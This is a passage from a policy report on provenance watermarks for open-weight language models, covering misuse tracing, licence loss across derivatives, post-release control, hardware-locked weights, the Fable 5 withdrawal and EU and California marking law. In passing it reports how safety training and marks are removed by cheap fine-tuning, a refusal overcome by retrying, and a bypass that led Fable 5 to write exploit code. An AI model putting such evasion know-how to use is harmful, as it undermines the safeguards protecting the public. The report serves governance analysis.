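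It is much harder to learn what people do with a text model after they download it. A mark could help trace a particular case only if the misuse leaves output to test. Spam and propaganda do, because they circulate in public. A hacker may leave only a few lines of code, which are too short and predictable to carry much of a watermark, and someone who asks a model about a pathogen may leave no text at all. Text watermarks are therefore least useful against the misuse that most worries supporters of staged release.

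### Switching to an unmarked model

A careful misuser can avoid a mark by choosing a model without one. How much capability they give up by doing so depends on how good the unmarked models are.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap may be larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in that field on *Open-weight models*, a page of its collected findings, but had found an average gap of four months in overall capability since the start of the year.

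Other tests give somewhat different results. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February in cybersecurity but only one from the previous December overall. Both the size of the gap and the kind of ability where it is larger depend on the models and tests.

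These figures show roughly what a misuser gives up by leaving a watermarked hosted model for an unmarked open one. The loss may be too small to matter. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Open models can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models didn't always get as far.

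For a mark in released weights, the more relevant comparison is between marked and unmarked open models. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the leading closed models. If Moonshot marked Kimi K3.1 Pro and nobody else marked anything, a misuser who switched to Ergo would lose 84 days of progress, or perhaps less if an unmarked model better than Ergo were available. If only Amazon marked its models, a misuser who switched from Ergo to Kimi would get a better model.

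Even if every developer began marking its models tomorrow, unmarked copies of older models would remain in circulation. People who used those copies to avoid the marks would give up no capability at first, but would give up more as new models improved. Someone attacking well-defended computers might notice the difference within months, but a spammer could be content with an old model for years.

Developers use similar reasoning to justify releasing weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of OpenAI's gpt-oss. If this suggests that releasing a model adds little risk, it also suggests that marking the model adds little protection, because misusers could turn to the other one.

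### Careless misusers

Many misusers probably don't take such care, because they don't know about marks or don't expect anyone to investigate. Even Cursor, a company with skilled engineers, left the name of its base model visible in its network traffic. Marks could therefore help catch a fair number of misusers and make misuse somewhat harder for the rest.

A simple formula shows what this depends on. Among cases of misuse that leave a text to test, the share that a detector would trace to a model is

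*m* × (1 − *a*) × *t*

where

- *m* is the share that would involve marked models if nobody tried to avoid them;
- *a* is the share of those misusers who switch models or remove the mark; and
- *t* is the share of the remaining texts in which the detector finds the mark.

If *m* is 60%, *a* is 30% and *t* is 40%, the detector would trace about 17% of cases. If 80% of misusers avoid the mark, it would trace about 5%. These numbers are illustrative. Tracing 17% of cases could be well worthwhile for police investigating fraud, but less so if the minority who avoid the mark did most of the damage.

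The share of users who avoid the mark could rise quickly, because one person can remove it and publish the unmarked model for others to use. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is a small obstacle, though the largest models would cost more to alter.

Most people who want a modified model want one that doesn't refuse requests, and they may not care about the mark. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, whereas text watermarks were still partly detectable after 500 steps in the durability tests. A model that no longer refuses requests could therefore still carry much of its mark. Researchers could easily test this.

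Some models can be misused without changing their weights, so any mark in the weights would remain intact. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

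### Indirect monitoring

Most users of the largest open-weight models probably rely on hosting companies, so some misuse should show up in those companies' logs. Other evidence comes from databases of AI incidents and people who report harm. Collecting such evidence is a form of indirect monitoring that doesn't require a mark.

Rao and colleagues describe the difficulties in NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report covers deployed AI systems in general and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists the difficulty of tracking the effects of open-weight models after release as one of the barriers. Because the report collects experts' opinions and published arguments, it is better evidence of which problems exist than of how serious they are.

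Hosts and developers share little information. A host's logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent, and the host may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Some tools avoid these problems by reporting only general patterns. Anthropic's Clio, for example, summarises how people use Claude but can't establish what a user intended to do with an answer.

Many organisations also don't look for violations. One participant said people can fine-tune models to produce sexual images of children, and that "a lot of orgs are not monitoring for that". Developers publish little about what they do when they find that someone has broken their terms.

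Incident databases have gaps of their own. They use different criteria, and what they record depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and victims may not know they can report one or may find it too much trouble. A model may also do slight harm to thousands of people without any of them noticing.

Marks could make these records more useful. If a victim submitted a fraudulent message long enough to test, the database could record which model had probably written it, and researchers could see whether one model kept appearing. But marks wouldn't persuade more victims to come forward or settle who should respond. Workshop participants asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once monitoring finds it, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

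## What control lasts after release, and who holds it

After a model is released, developers, hosting platforms, companies that run models for others, and governments each keep some control over it, but none of them can reach every copy. Whoever ought to fix a problem with the model can use only the powers that remain, the weakest of which is persuasion.

### Updates and support

A developer that finds a fault in its model can publish a corrected version and advise people to switch, but it can't make them. Someone who benefits from the fault has little reason to update.

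A developer has more influence over people who also buy something from it. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models but also sells access to models on its own servers. In August 2026, it announced regional endpoints and priority tiers for this service in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Like any hosted provider, Mistral can replace a faulty version for all the service's customers at once. Customers who dislike the change can run the public weights on another host. A developer with a cheap and reliable service might therefore control most use of its model, but only while customers choose to stay.

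People who do want an update need to know that it is genuine. NVIDIA cryptographically signs each model in its catalogue, along with a list of hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Users can then confirm that the files came from NVIDIA and that nobody has altered them. The signature doesn't give NVIDIA any control over what users do with the model afterwards.

### Licences

A licence can turn advice into a legal duty, which the developer normally has to enforce itself.

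Many developers have given up the power to restrict how their models are used. Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy, made up 3.4%. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the work, and its full list of conditions on redistribution includes no ban on particular uses. The Open Source Definition, the standard for open-source software, rules out such bans. In 2026 NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, for its Nemotron language models and several other families, according to the Linux Foundation.

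Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) let people use and modify a model but forbid certain uses, usually in an annex of about 13 provisions, as CEPA explains. The restrictions generally apply to derivatives too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats a RAIL model with a non-RAIL descendant as a licence conflict.

The next user can follow a licence restriction only if they know about it. Fine-tuning or merging a model changes its weights but doesn't copy its licence, so each person who uploads a derivative has to restate the terms. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often uploaders do so.

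In October 2025 Xu and colleagues collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and used model cards, tags and names to identify 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives. They then used a program to search the licences for restrictions on harmful uses. In a test on 200 licence texts, 96% of the restrictions the program reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed. They picked out 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced their 133,812 descendants up to ten steps down the chain.

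Public evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, so each further step removed about 41% of the remaining evidence. Results were broadly similar for descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

Xu and colleagues also calculated the share of descendants for which there was enough public evidence to judge which terms applied. It was 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, and fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there. Raising that threshold to 30% moves the horizon only to the sixth step.

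The loss at the first step probably matters more than the horizon, because most descendants are within a few steps of the original and more than three in five immediate derivatives already lack clear evidence.

A missing licence doesn't prove that anyone has violated licence terms. Xu and colleagues point out that legal duties don't expire after a certain number of steps, and that their audit covers what is visible on one platform, not what a court would enforce. But a downstream developer who wants to obey the terms needs to know what they are.

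They compared models with Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. On a scale from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the GPL, the average score fell to 0.42 after two steps but then roughly levelled off. This suggests that explicit records help restrictions last. The comparison is imperfect because the GPL concerns sharing code rather than preventing harm, and the two measures differ.

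Licence terms can also get lost when developers fine-tune a model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that 10.22% of the parent models in fine-tuning links had no stated licence, compared with 25.92% of the derivatives. In 8.05% of these links, the downstream developer had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, about twice the rate for quantization. One possible reason is that people who have spent money on fine-tuning think of the result as entirely their own. If someone relabels a Llama derivative as Apache 2.0, the next user may believe that it has no use restrictions.

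A clear licence label can also hide missing licence information earlier in the supply chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 supply chains that link datasets, models and software. In 91,067 of them (39%), a component with an unknown licence led to one with a definite licence.

Distillation is harder still for a licence to cover. Moming Duan drafted a licence called MG-BY-SA, meant to cover models trained on another model's output, but withdrew it in December 2025. "There is no reliable way to verify whether distillation has actually occurred," Duan (2025) wrote in *Output derivatives clause*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review list. A later message in the discussion presented a revised draft requiring distilled models to carry a notice that names their source's licence. Honest developers could comply, but the requirement wouldn't help anyone detect distilled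 models released without the notice.

### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can refuse to distribute a model whether or not the model's licence restricts use. It can also control who downloads the files and what uploaders must disclose.

Some models on Hugging Face are gated, meaning users must apply for access before downloading them (*When Models Meet Users*, 2026). Gating can keep out people who won't identify themselves, and it records who received the files. But it controls only the first download, not later copying, as the LLaMA leak showed.

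Takedowns don't reach existing copies either, so speed matters. People download gpt-oss-120b three million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. If Hugging Face removed a model that popular after a week, people would already have downloaded it about 700,000 times, though many of these downloads would be repeats. Hugging Face would also have to find derivatives uploaded under other names, and other platforms might keep hosting the model.

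Platforms could do more about missing licences. Xu and colleagues simulated three policies for models without usable licence information. Two of them fill in the missing terms from a model's ancestors, using either the strictest terms or those the ancestors agree on. These two policies did not move the seven-step horizon until the platform applied them to more than half of the affected models, and they worked reliably only when it applied them to nearly all. They are limited because many models have no ancestor with known terms.

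The third policy requires every model to declare a licence. It moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps when applied to half of the affected models, and to 19.8 when applied to three quarters. These figures somewhat overstate the policy's benefit, because the simulation treats a model as restricted if no ancestor's terms are known. This makes the model's status formally clear, even though its original developer may never have wanted a restriction. A real platform would have to ask uploaders for the terms, and some wouldn't know them while others might lie.

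### Companies that run models for others

Companies that supply computing power probably have the strongest control over published weights, at least for the largest models. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory would require 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But a model with eight billion weights stored at four bits each takes up about four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

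A hosting service that offers K3 can cut off a customer, but a company that rents out general-purpose servers may not know what its customers are running.

Governments can use these companies to reach users, for example through export controls, which require a company to get permission before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that such controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places that many users have to pass through and that a government can regulate.

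In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law and Economics argues that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to the places where people use AI, including cloud services, APIs, identity systems, monitoring tools and security controls. A cloud company has a legal address and bills its customers, so it is much easier to regulate than a file that thousands of people have copied. American politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare.

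Model weights are a poor point of control once they are published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that controlled exports of certain closed models' weights but excluded published ones. Requiring permission to export a file that anyone abroad can already download would achieve very little. Applying controls before publication would effectively prevent open release, because developers would have to check who each recipient was. The law and policy site Just Security warns that such controls would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

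Controls on chips act even earlier, by making it harder to train a model. They seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing power, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), but DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models, because developers can also make progress through more efficient methods.

Regulating cloud companies has drawbacks too. Customers can move to a provider in another country, and *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* (Tech Policy Press) warns that broader controls could leave governments knowing less about where models go. A rule aimed at American hosts would therefore work best against customers who have no good foreign alternative.

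Confidential computing could weaken this chokepoint further. It runs programs in a protected part of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, so that even the company operating the server can't inspect them. A hospital might want this to protect its patients' records, but the same protection makes it harder for a cloud company to tell whether a customer is running a forbidden model.

### Keeping the weights locked

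The same technology can give a developer lasting control over weights that leave its servers, if it never distributes them in readable form. The developer encrypts the files and releases the key only to an approved machine. Slides by the security company DigiCert give the example of a hospital that runs a vendor's diagnostic model. The weights are decrypted only inside the protected hardware, so the hospital can't extract the model, and the vendor can't see the patients' scans.

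In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a preview of an open standard for this arrangement, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It works as follows, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them.
2. The customer's machine asks a key broker, the service that controls access to the key, for a challenge that it can use only once.
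3. The machine's processor, and its graphics chip if required, produce signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact software running at that moment.
4. The broker checks that the evidence is valid, current and from hardware whose approval nobody has revoked.
5. If everything matches the conditions, the broker sends the key in a form that only that machine can open. Otherwise the machine gets no key.

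The developer can therefore refuse a customer by setting conditions that the customer's machine doesn't meet. It can also withdraw access later, and the broker will deny the key when the machine next requests it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that earlier confidential AI protected customers from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration is an ordinary program that uses made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Outsiders can use the 91 tests that come with it to check whether the program follows the protocol correctly, but the tests skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip, so passing them doesn't show that any real machine is secure.

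Physical attacks on the hardware are a more basic weakness. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, the broker can't tell their forged evidence from genuine evidence. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. One successful attack could end the developer's control, because the attacker could publish the decrypted weights and nobody would need the broker again.

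A developer can split a model instead of locking it with a key. It distributes most of the model's layers but keeps a few on its own server. A user's computer runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the missing layers and returns its results so the computer can finish predicting the next token. The developer can cut off a user by refusing to process their requests.

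Splitting a model makes it slower, because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token. If each exchange adds 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes an extra 25 seconds. The intermediate results sent to the server may also reveal a good deal about the user's text. Someone with enough recorded exchanges could try to train a replacement for the missing layers, which would be easier if the developer withheld only a small part of the model.

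Developers could put encrypted or incomplete files on Hugging Face for anyone to download, but these wouldn't be open-weight models in the usual sense, because running them would still require the key broker's approval or the developer's server. These files can still offer the privacy of running a model on one's own machines, but users would depend on the supplier. Outside researchers couldn't examine the model's internals unless the developer allowed it.

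### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The clearest example of a government using a developer's control over a hosted model is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that it gave only to selected partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Khawam describes the order as requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department.

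Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, even though the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. Its other models remained available.

The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In its own tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration.

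The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

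Fable 5 was much easier to correct because Anthropic hosted it instead of publishing its weights. If Anthropic had published them, it could have offered the new classifier only as an option. Casper and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can trivially disable filters that are separate from the model.

It was also much easier to take away from people who had done nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the order had deprived defenders of the best models. The day after the shutdown, Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models.

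Anthropic operated the switch, but the government decided when to use it. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Governments can also influence developers less formally, as when Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

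Hosted control also reduced customers' privacy. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

### Who can refuse, who can revoke, and what marks add

The table shows who holds the main powers under each arrangement. A government with authority over a holder may be able to use that holder's powers.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a new user | Who can stop an existing user |
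|---|---|---|
| Published weights, permissive licence | Each platform or host, for its own service | Each host, for its own customers |
| Published weights, restrictive licence | The same companies, and the developer on paper | The same hosts, and a court if the developer can find and sue the user |
| Gated download | Whoever approves applications, until someone shares a copy | The same as for other published weights |
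| Encrypted or hardware-locked weights | Whoever controls the key | Whoever controls the key, unless someone has extracted the weights |
| Split model | Whoever runs the missing layers | The same party, unless someone has replaced those layers |
| Hosted model | The developer | The developer |

An identification mark wouldn't change any of these entries, but it could help the people who hold these powers decide when to use them.

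Provenance marks would help most when a developer suspects a company of breaking the developer's restrictive licence, because a match would give the developer evidence for a claim.

Xu and colleagues want to go further and embed licence information in the weights so that derivatives inherit it, though they acknowledge that the technology is at an early stage. The mark would only need to identify the original model, so that people could look up its terms. But text watermarks often fade during fine-tuning, which is also when many licences go missing, so a platform that has the files of both the original and the derivative may do better with a heritage test. Neither method would help if the original developer never stated any terms.

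A mark unique to each customer could also help trace a leak of locked weights. The developer could then refuse that customer further keys, but the leaked model would keep working without them.

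## What governments require of those who release weights

None of the main laws on marking AI-generated content clearly requires a developer to build a lasting mark into a language model's weights before publishing them. The EU, California and China impose most duties on companies that offer a finished product or distribute its output. The table shows what each rule or policy requires and who must comply.

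| Rule or policy | What it demands | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Identification of machine-made content, including text | Whoever offers the AI system, often a downstream developer |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Mostly neither, but documentation and, for the most capable models, risk reduction | The model's developer |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Identification of images, video and audio, and some restriction | Large providers, their licensees and, from 2027, hosting platforms |
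| China's labelling measures | Identification, including of text | Online services, content platforms and people who post |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Neither | Federal agencies |
| House chairmen's proposals on Chinese models (2026, not law) | Restriction | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even for free. The provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and give people who may see the output a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark without a detector doesn't comply.

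The Act sets four criteria for these methods, which the guidelines define roughly as follows:

- **Effectiveness:** people can use the method to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliability:** the method is accurate under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system generates.
- **Robustness:** it stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperability:** marking and detection work across different companies' systems.

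A provider has to meet the criteria only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission takes the view that feasibility doesn't depend on what a particular company can manage, so a start-up can't use a lack of watermarking experts as an excuse. But the state of the art excludes methods that are still experimental. Most marks in language model weights exist only in research papers, so a company could reasonably argue that the law doesn't yet require them.

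The duty to mark output doesn't cover source code, very short outputs, corrections of grammar and spelling, or translations. A company that runs its own service can try to switch the watermark off for these tasks, but a mark in the weights would appear in exempt and non-exempt text alike.

Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems that were already on the market, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Nobody has to mark content that a system generated before August.

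A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €150,000.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026, but said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

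### Why publishing weights usually falls outside the duty

Open-source release doesn't exempt an AI system from Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act excludes open-source systems from most of its other rules, but according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), this exclusion has little practical effect because it doesn't cover the systems that carry most of the obligations.

Developers who publish only weights fall outside the duty for a different reason, because it applies to systems and the Act doesn't treat a model as a system. A recital to the Act, which Open Future (2025) quotes, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Under the guidelines, providers of open-source models and other components therefore have no Article 50 marking duty if what they release isn't itself a system. The Commission only encourages them to add marks where this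 is proportionate and feasible.

Moonshot, for example, has to mark the text that its own chatbot writes for people in the EU, because the chatbot is a system. It doesn't have to mark anything when it uploads the Kimi K3 weights to Hugging Face. If a French company then builds a customer service assistant on those weights and offers it under its own name, that company becomes the provider and has to supply both the mark and the detector.

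Someone who runs a smaller open-weight model at home may have no duties under the Act. Its labelling rules for deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The guidelines give the example of a private person who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media, though other laws may still forbid the deepfakes. A person can download weights, generate unmarked text and post it without anyone having broken the marking rule.

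The line between a model and a system won't always be obvious. A repository that contains only weights is clearly not a system, while a desktop app that comes with a model and a chat window clearly is. Many releases fall in between, with sample code that lets a user start a conversation after typing a few commands. The guidelines exclude components that don't constitute a system "in part or in whole", which leaves regulators some room to decide that such a release is a system.

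Article 50(2) also requires less identification than many supporters of provenance marks want. A provider has to make its output recognisable as artificial, but it doesn't have to help anyone trace a derived model, so the law doesn't require fingerprints or heritage tests. The guidelines say that information about the creator of the content should not be processed for marking or detection, which would make it hard to comply by using a watermark unique to each user.

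### How the Code of Practice treats open-weight models

The Commission asked independent experts to draft a voluntary code that providers could follow to demonstrate compliance. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft, from December 2025, suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training to make compliance easier for downstream developers.

Puccetti's study for the Commission, completed the next month, also favoured marks in the weights, which it calls "structural marking". It divides methods for text into five groups and finds that this group suits open-weight models best. But it rates structural marking as less effective, robust and reliable than an ordinary watermark, partly because the detector needs longer texts.

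One method it describes needs no special training procedure. The developer adds watermarked text to the training data, and the model learns the pattern along with the rest of the data. In one experiment, the mark became statistically detectable when 5% of the training text was watermarked, and another method needed only 1%.

Puccetti acknowledges that fine-tuning can remove structural marks, but notes that it requires powerful hardware that the average user may not have. This is a fair point about most users, but it is less reassuring about whether the mark will last, because only one person needs to publish an unmarked copy.

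The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is much less demanding for open-weight developers than the first draft was. Signatories that offer AI systems must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Signatories that provide models are only "encouraged" to add watermarks at the model level, and the Code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

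Even a developer that accepts this encouragement might not put anything in the weights. The Code uses "model watermarking" to mean a mark added to text as the system generates it, which is how many ordinary watermarks work. A developer could publish watermarking software next to the weights and reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation. An honest downstream developer would find the software useful, but anyone else could leave it out.

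The Code makes two other concessions to open release:

- **Removing marks.** Signatories normally have to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, the information attached to a file that records its origin. With open-source licences, they only have to mention in the documentation that users should leave it in place, so the licence can stay free of restrictions.
- **Signing keys.** Signatories have to sign metadata digitally and keep the key secret. The Code relaxes this where secure storage isn't possible and gives local deployment as an example. If a program on a user's computer signs files by itself, the user may be able to extract the key and sign anything.

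Both concessions concern metadata, which plain text can't carry. They matter more for images and for documents such as PDFs.

The Code's tests also don't cover the main weakness of marks in weights, which is that changes to the model can remove them. Signatories must check that their marks withstand changes to the content, such as paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate removal, but none of the listed tests involves fine-tuning, merging or quantizing the model. A developer could therefore pass them all with a watermark that disappears as soon as someone adapts the model.

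The Code encourages developers to supply a detector before they put a model on the market. In 2023, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues wanted to make this a legal requirement, and Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the group that drafted this part of the Code. For now, signatories may limit access to text detectors to verified experts, because the results can mislead. If a company that built its own detector closes down or withdraws it without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still test older content. That would be especially valuable for open-weight models, which people can keep using after the developer has closed down.

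By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). Those that signed the part on marking include Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, all of which have released open weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI weren't on the list in September. The law doesn't require them to sign, but any of them that offers a system in the EU has to prove compliance in another way. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may get more requests for information.

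### Whether downstream developers can comply

A company that hosts an open-weight model can watermark the model's output fairly easily. Because it runs the sampler, it can use the same kinds of watermark as a closed provider, and its customers can't switch the watermark off. Open weights therefore don't make compliance harder for the company, and a mark in the weights is mainly a convenience.

Compliance is harder for a company that gives customers a program to run on their own computers. The company can include a watermark in the program, but a skilled customer can extract the weights and run them with other software. Bontcheva and colleagues recognise, in their rules on metadata, that signatories can't guarantee what happens downstream. The Act's technical feasibility limit probably protects a company that ships a working watermark, but neither the Code nor the guidelines specifies how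 hard the watermark must be to bypass.

Downstream developers may also rely on a mark the original developer put in the weights, but they remain responsible for showing that it meets the four criteria. Such marks have survived fine-tuning poorly in tests, so developers who fine-tune the model would be unwise to assume that the mark still works. A careful company would test its own version and often have to add a new watermark.

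The EU has placed the legal duty to mark generated text on companies that sell or offer products. Regulators can find and fine these companies, so ordinary businesses should produce a lot of marked text. The duty does little about anonymous misuse of downloaded models, because the people responsible are unlikely to register as providers.

### The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models directly, but mostly for other purposes. Since August 2025, they have had to document their models for regulators and downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

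The EU AI Act exempts developers from providing most of the technical documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this as one of four exemptions for open source. According to inno3's *Open source and AI*, the main remaining duties are to respect copyright and describe the training data, and the Commission could impose penalties only from August 2026. Neither duty helps anyone recognise a model's text or restricts who may use the model.

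The exemption depends on the licence, and some well-known open-weight models may not qualify. The Act describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the material. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts large commercial hosts, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosts to pass a security review, is easier to defend. Orrick points out that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models allow "safety-oriented" terms that reasonably restrict uses with significant risks to health, security or safety. But Z.AI's condition depends on a company's revenue, not on how it uses the model.

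The exemption from documentation also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights. According to the guidelines on Article 50, marking at the model level may, where appropriate, form part of this work. This is the most plausible way that current EU law could lead to a mark in published weights, but developers can choose other measures. The duty to reduce risks could also lead a developer to restrict access or delay release, if it decides that nothing else would reduce them.

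### California's rules for platforms and licensees

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to "covered providers", which the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines as those whose AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), their three main duties are to build a hidden disclosure into the content, let users add a visible one and offer a free public detection tool.

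These duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. The Act's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but lawmakers removed the word from the passages that set out the duties, as LexBlog explains. The Act therefore doesn't require developers of text-only models to mark the models' output.

The Act requires the hidden disclosure in an image to name the provider and the system, as far as this is feasible and reasonable, whereas EU law requires only that people can recognise the content as artificial.

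The Act also requires a covered provider that licenses its system to bind licensees by contract to keep the system capable of making the disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This restriction on use suits a company with a few known business customers but fits open weights badly. Apache 2.0 grants rights that the developer can't revoke from people who comply with it, and a developer that doesn't know who has the files won't usually learn that somebody has altered them.

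It is also unclear when a developer of open weights would become a covered provider. A company can count visitors to its own website, but not the people who run its model elsewhere, and a million downloads may come from far fewer than a million users.

From January 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output (Mayer Brown, 2025). The National Law Review reports that these platforms include websites that let Californians download a system's source code or model weights, so they include sites like Hugging Face. Unlike Article 50(2), the rule applies where people obtain the weights.

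The law could affect image generators considerably, since none of the popular open-weight ones that Casper and colleagues examined documented a provenance method. A platform could try to find out which generators make the disclosures, or it could avoid asking, since the law applies only to systems it knowingly offers. Not asking becomes riskier once someone has complained about a particular model.

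The platform would also have to decide whether downloadable weights count as placing a disclosure. If a separate script in the same repository adds the disclosure, the model complies only when users run the script. A mark built into the weights would meet the requirement more clearly, so this rule may do more to encourage such marks than anything in EU law, though only for images, video and audio. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. State authorities enforce the Act and private citizens can't sue under it, according to Morgan Lewis.

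The rules may change again before 2027. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering amendments to several requirements when the Act took effect.

### China's labels for services and their users

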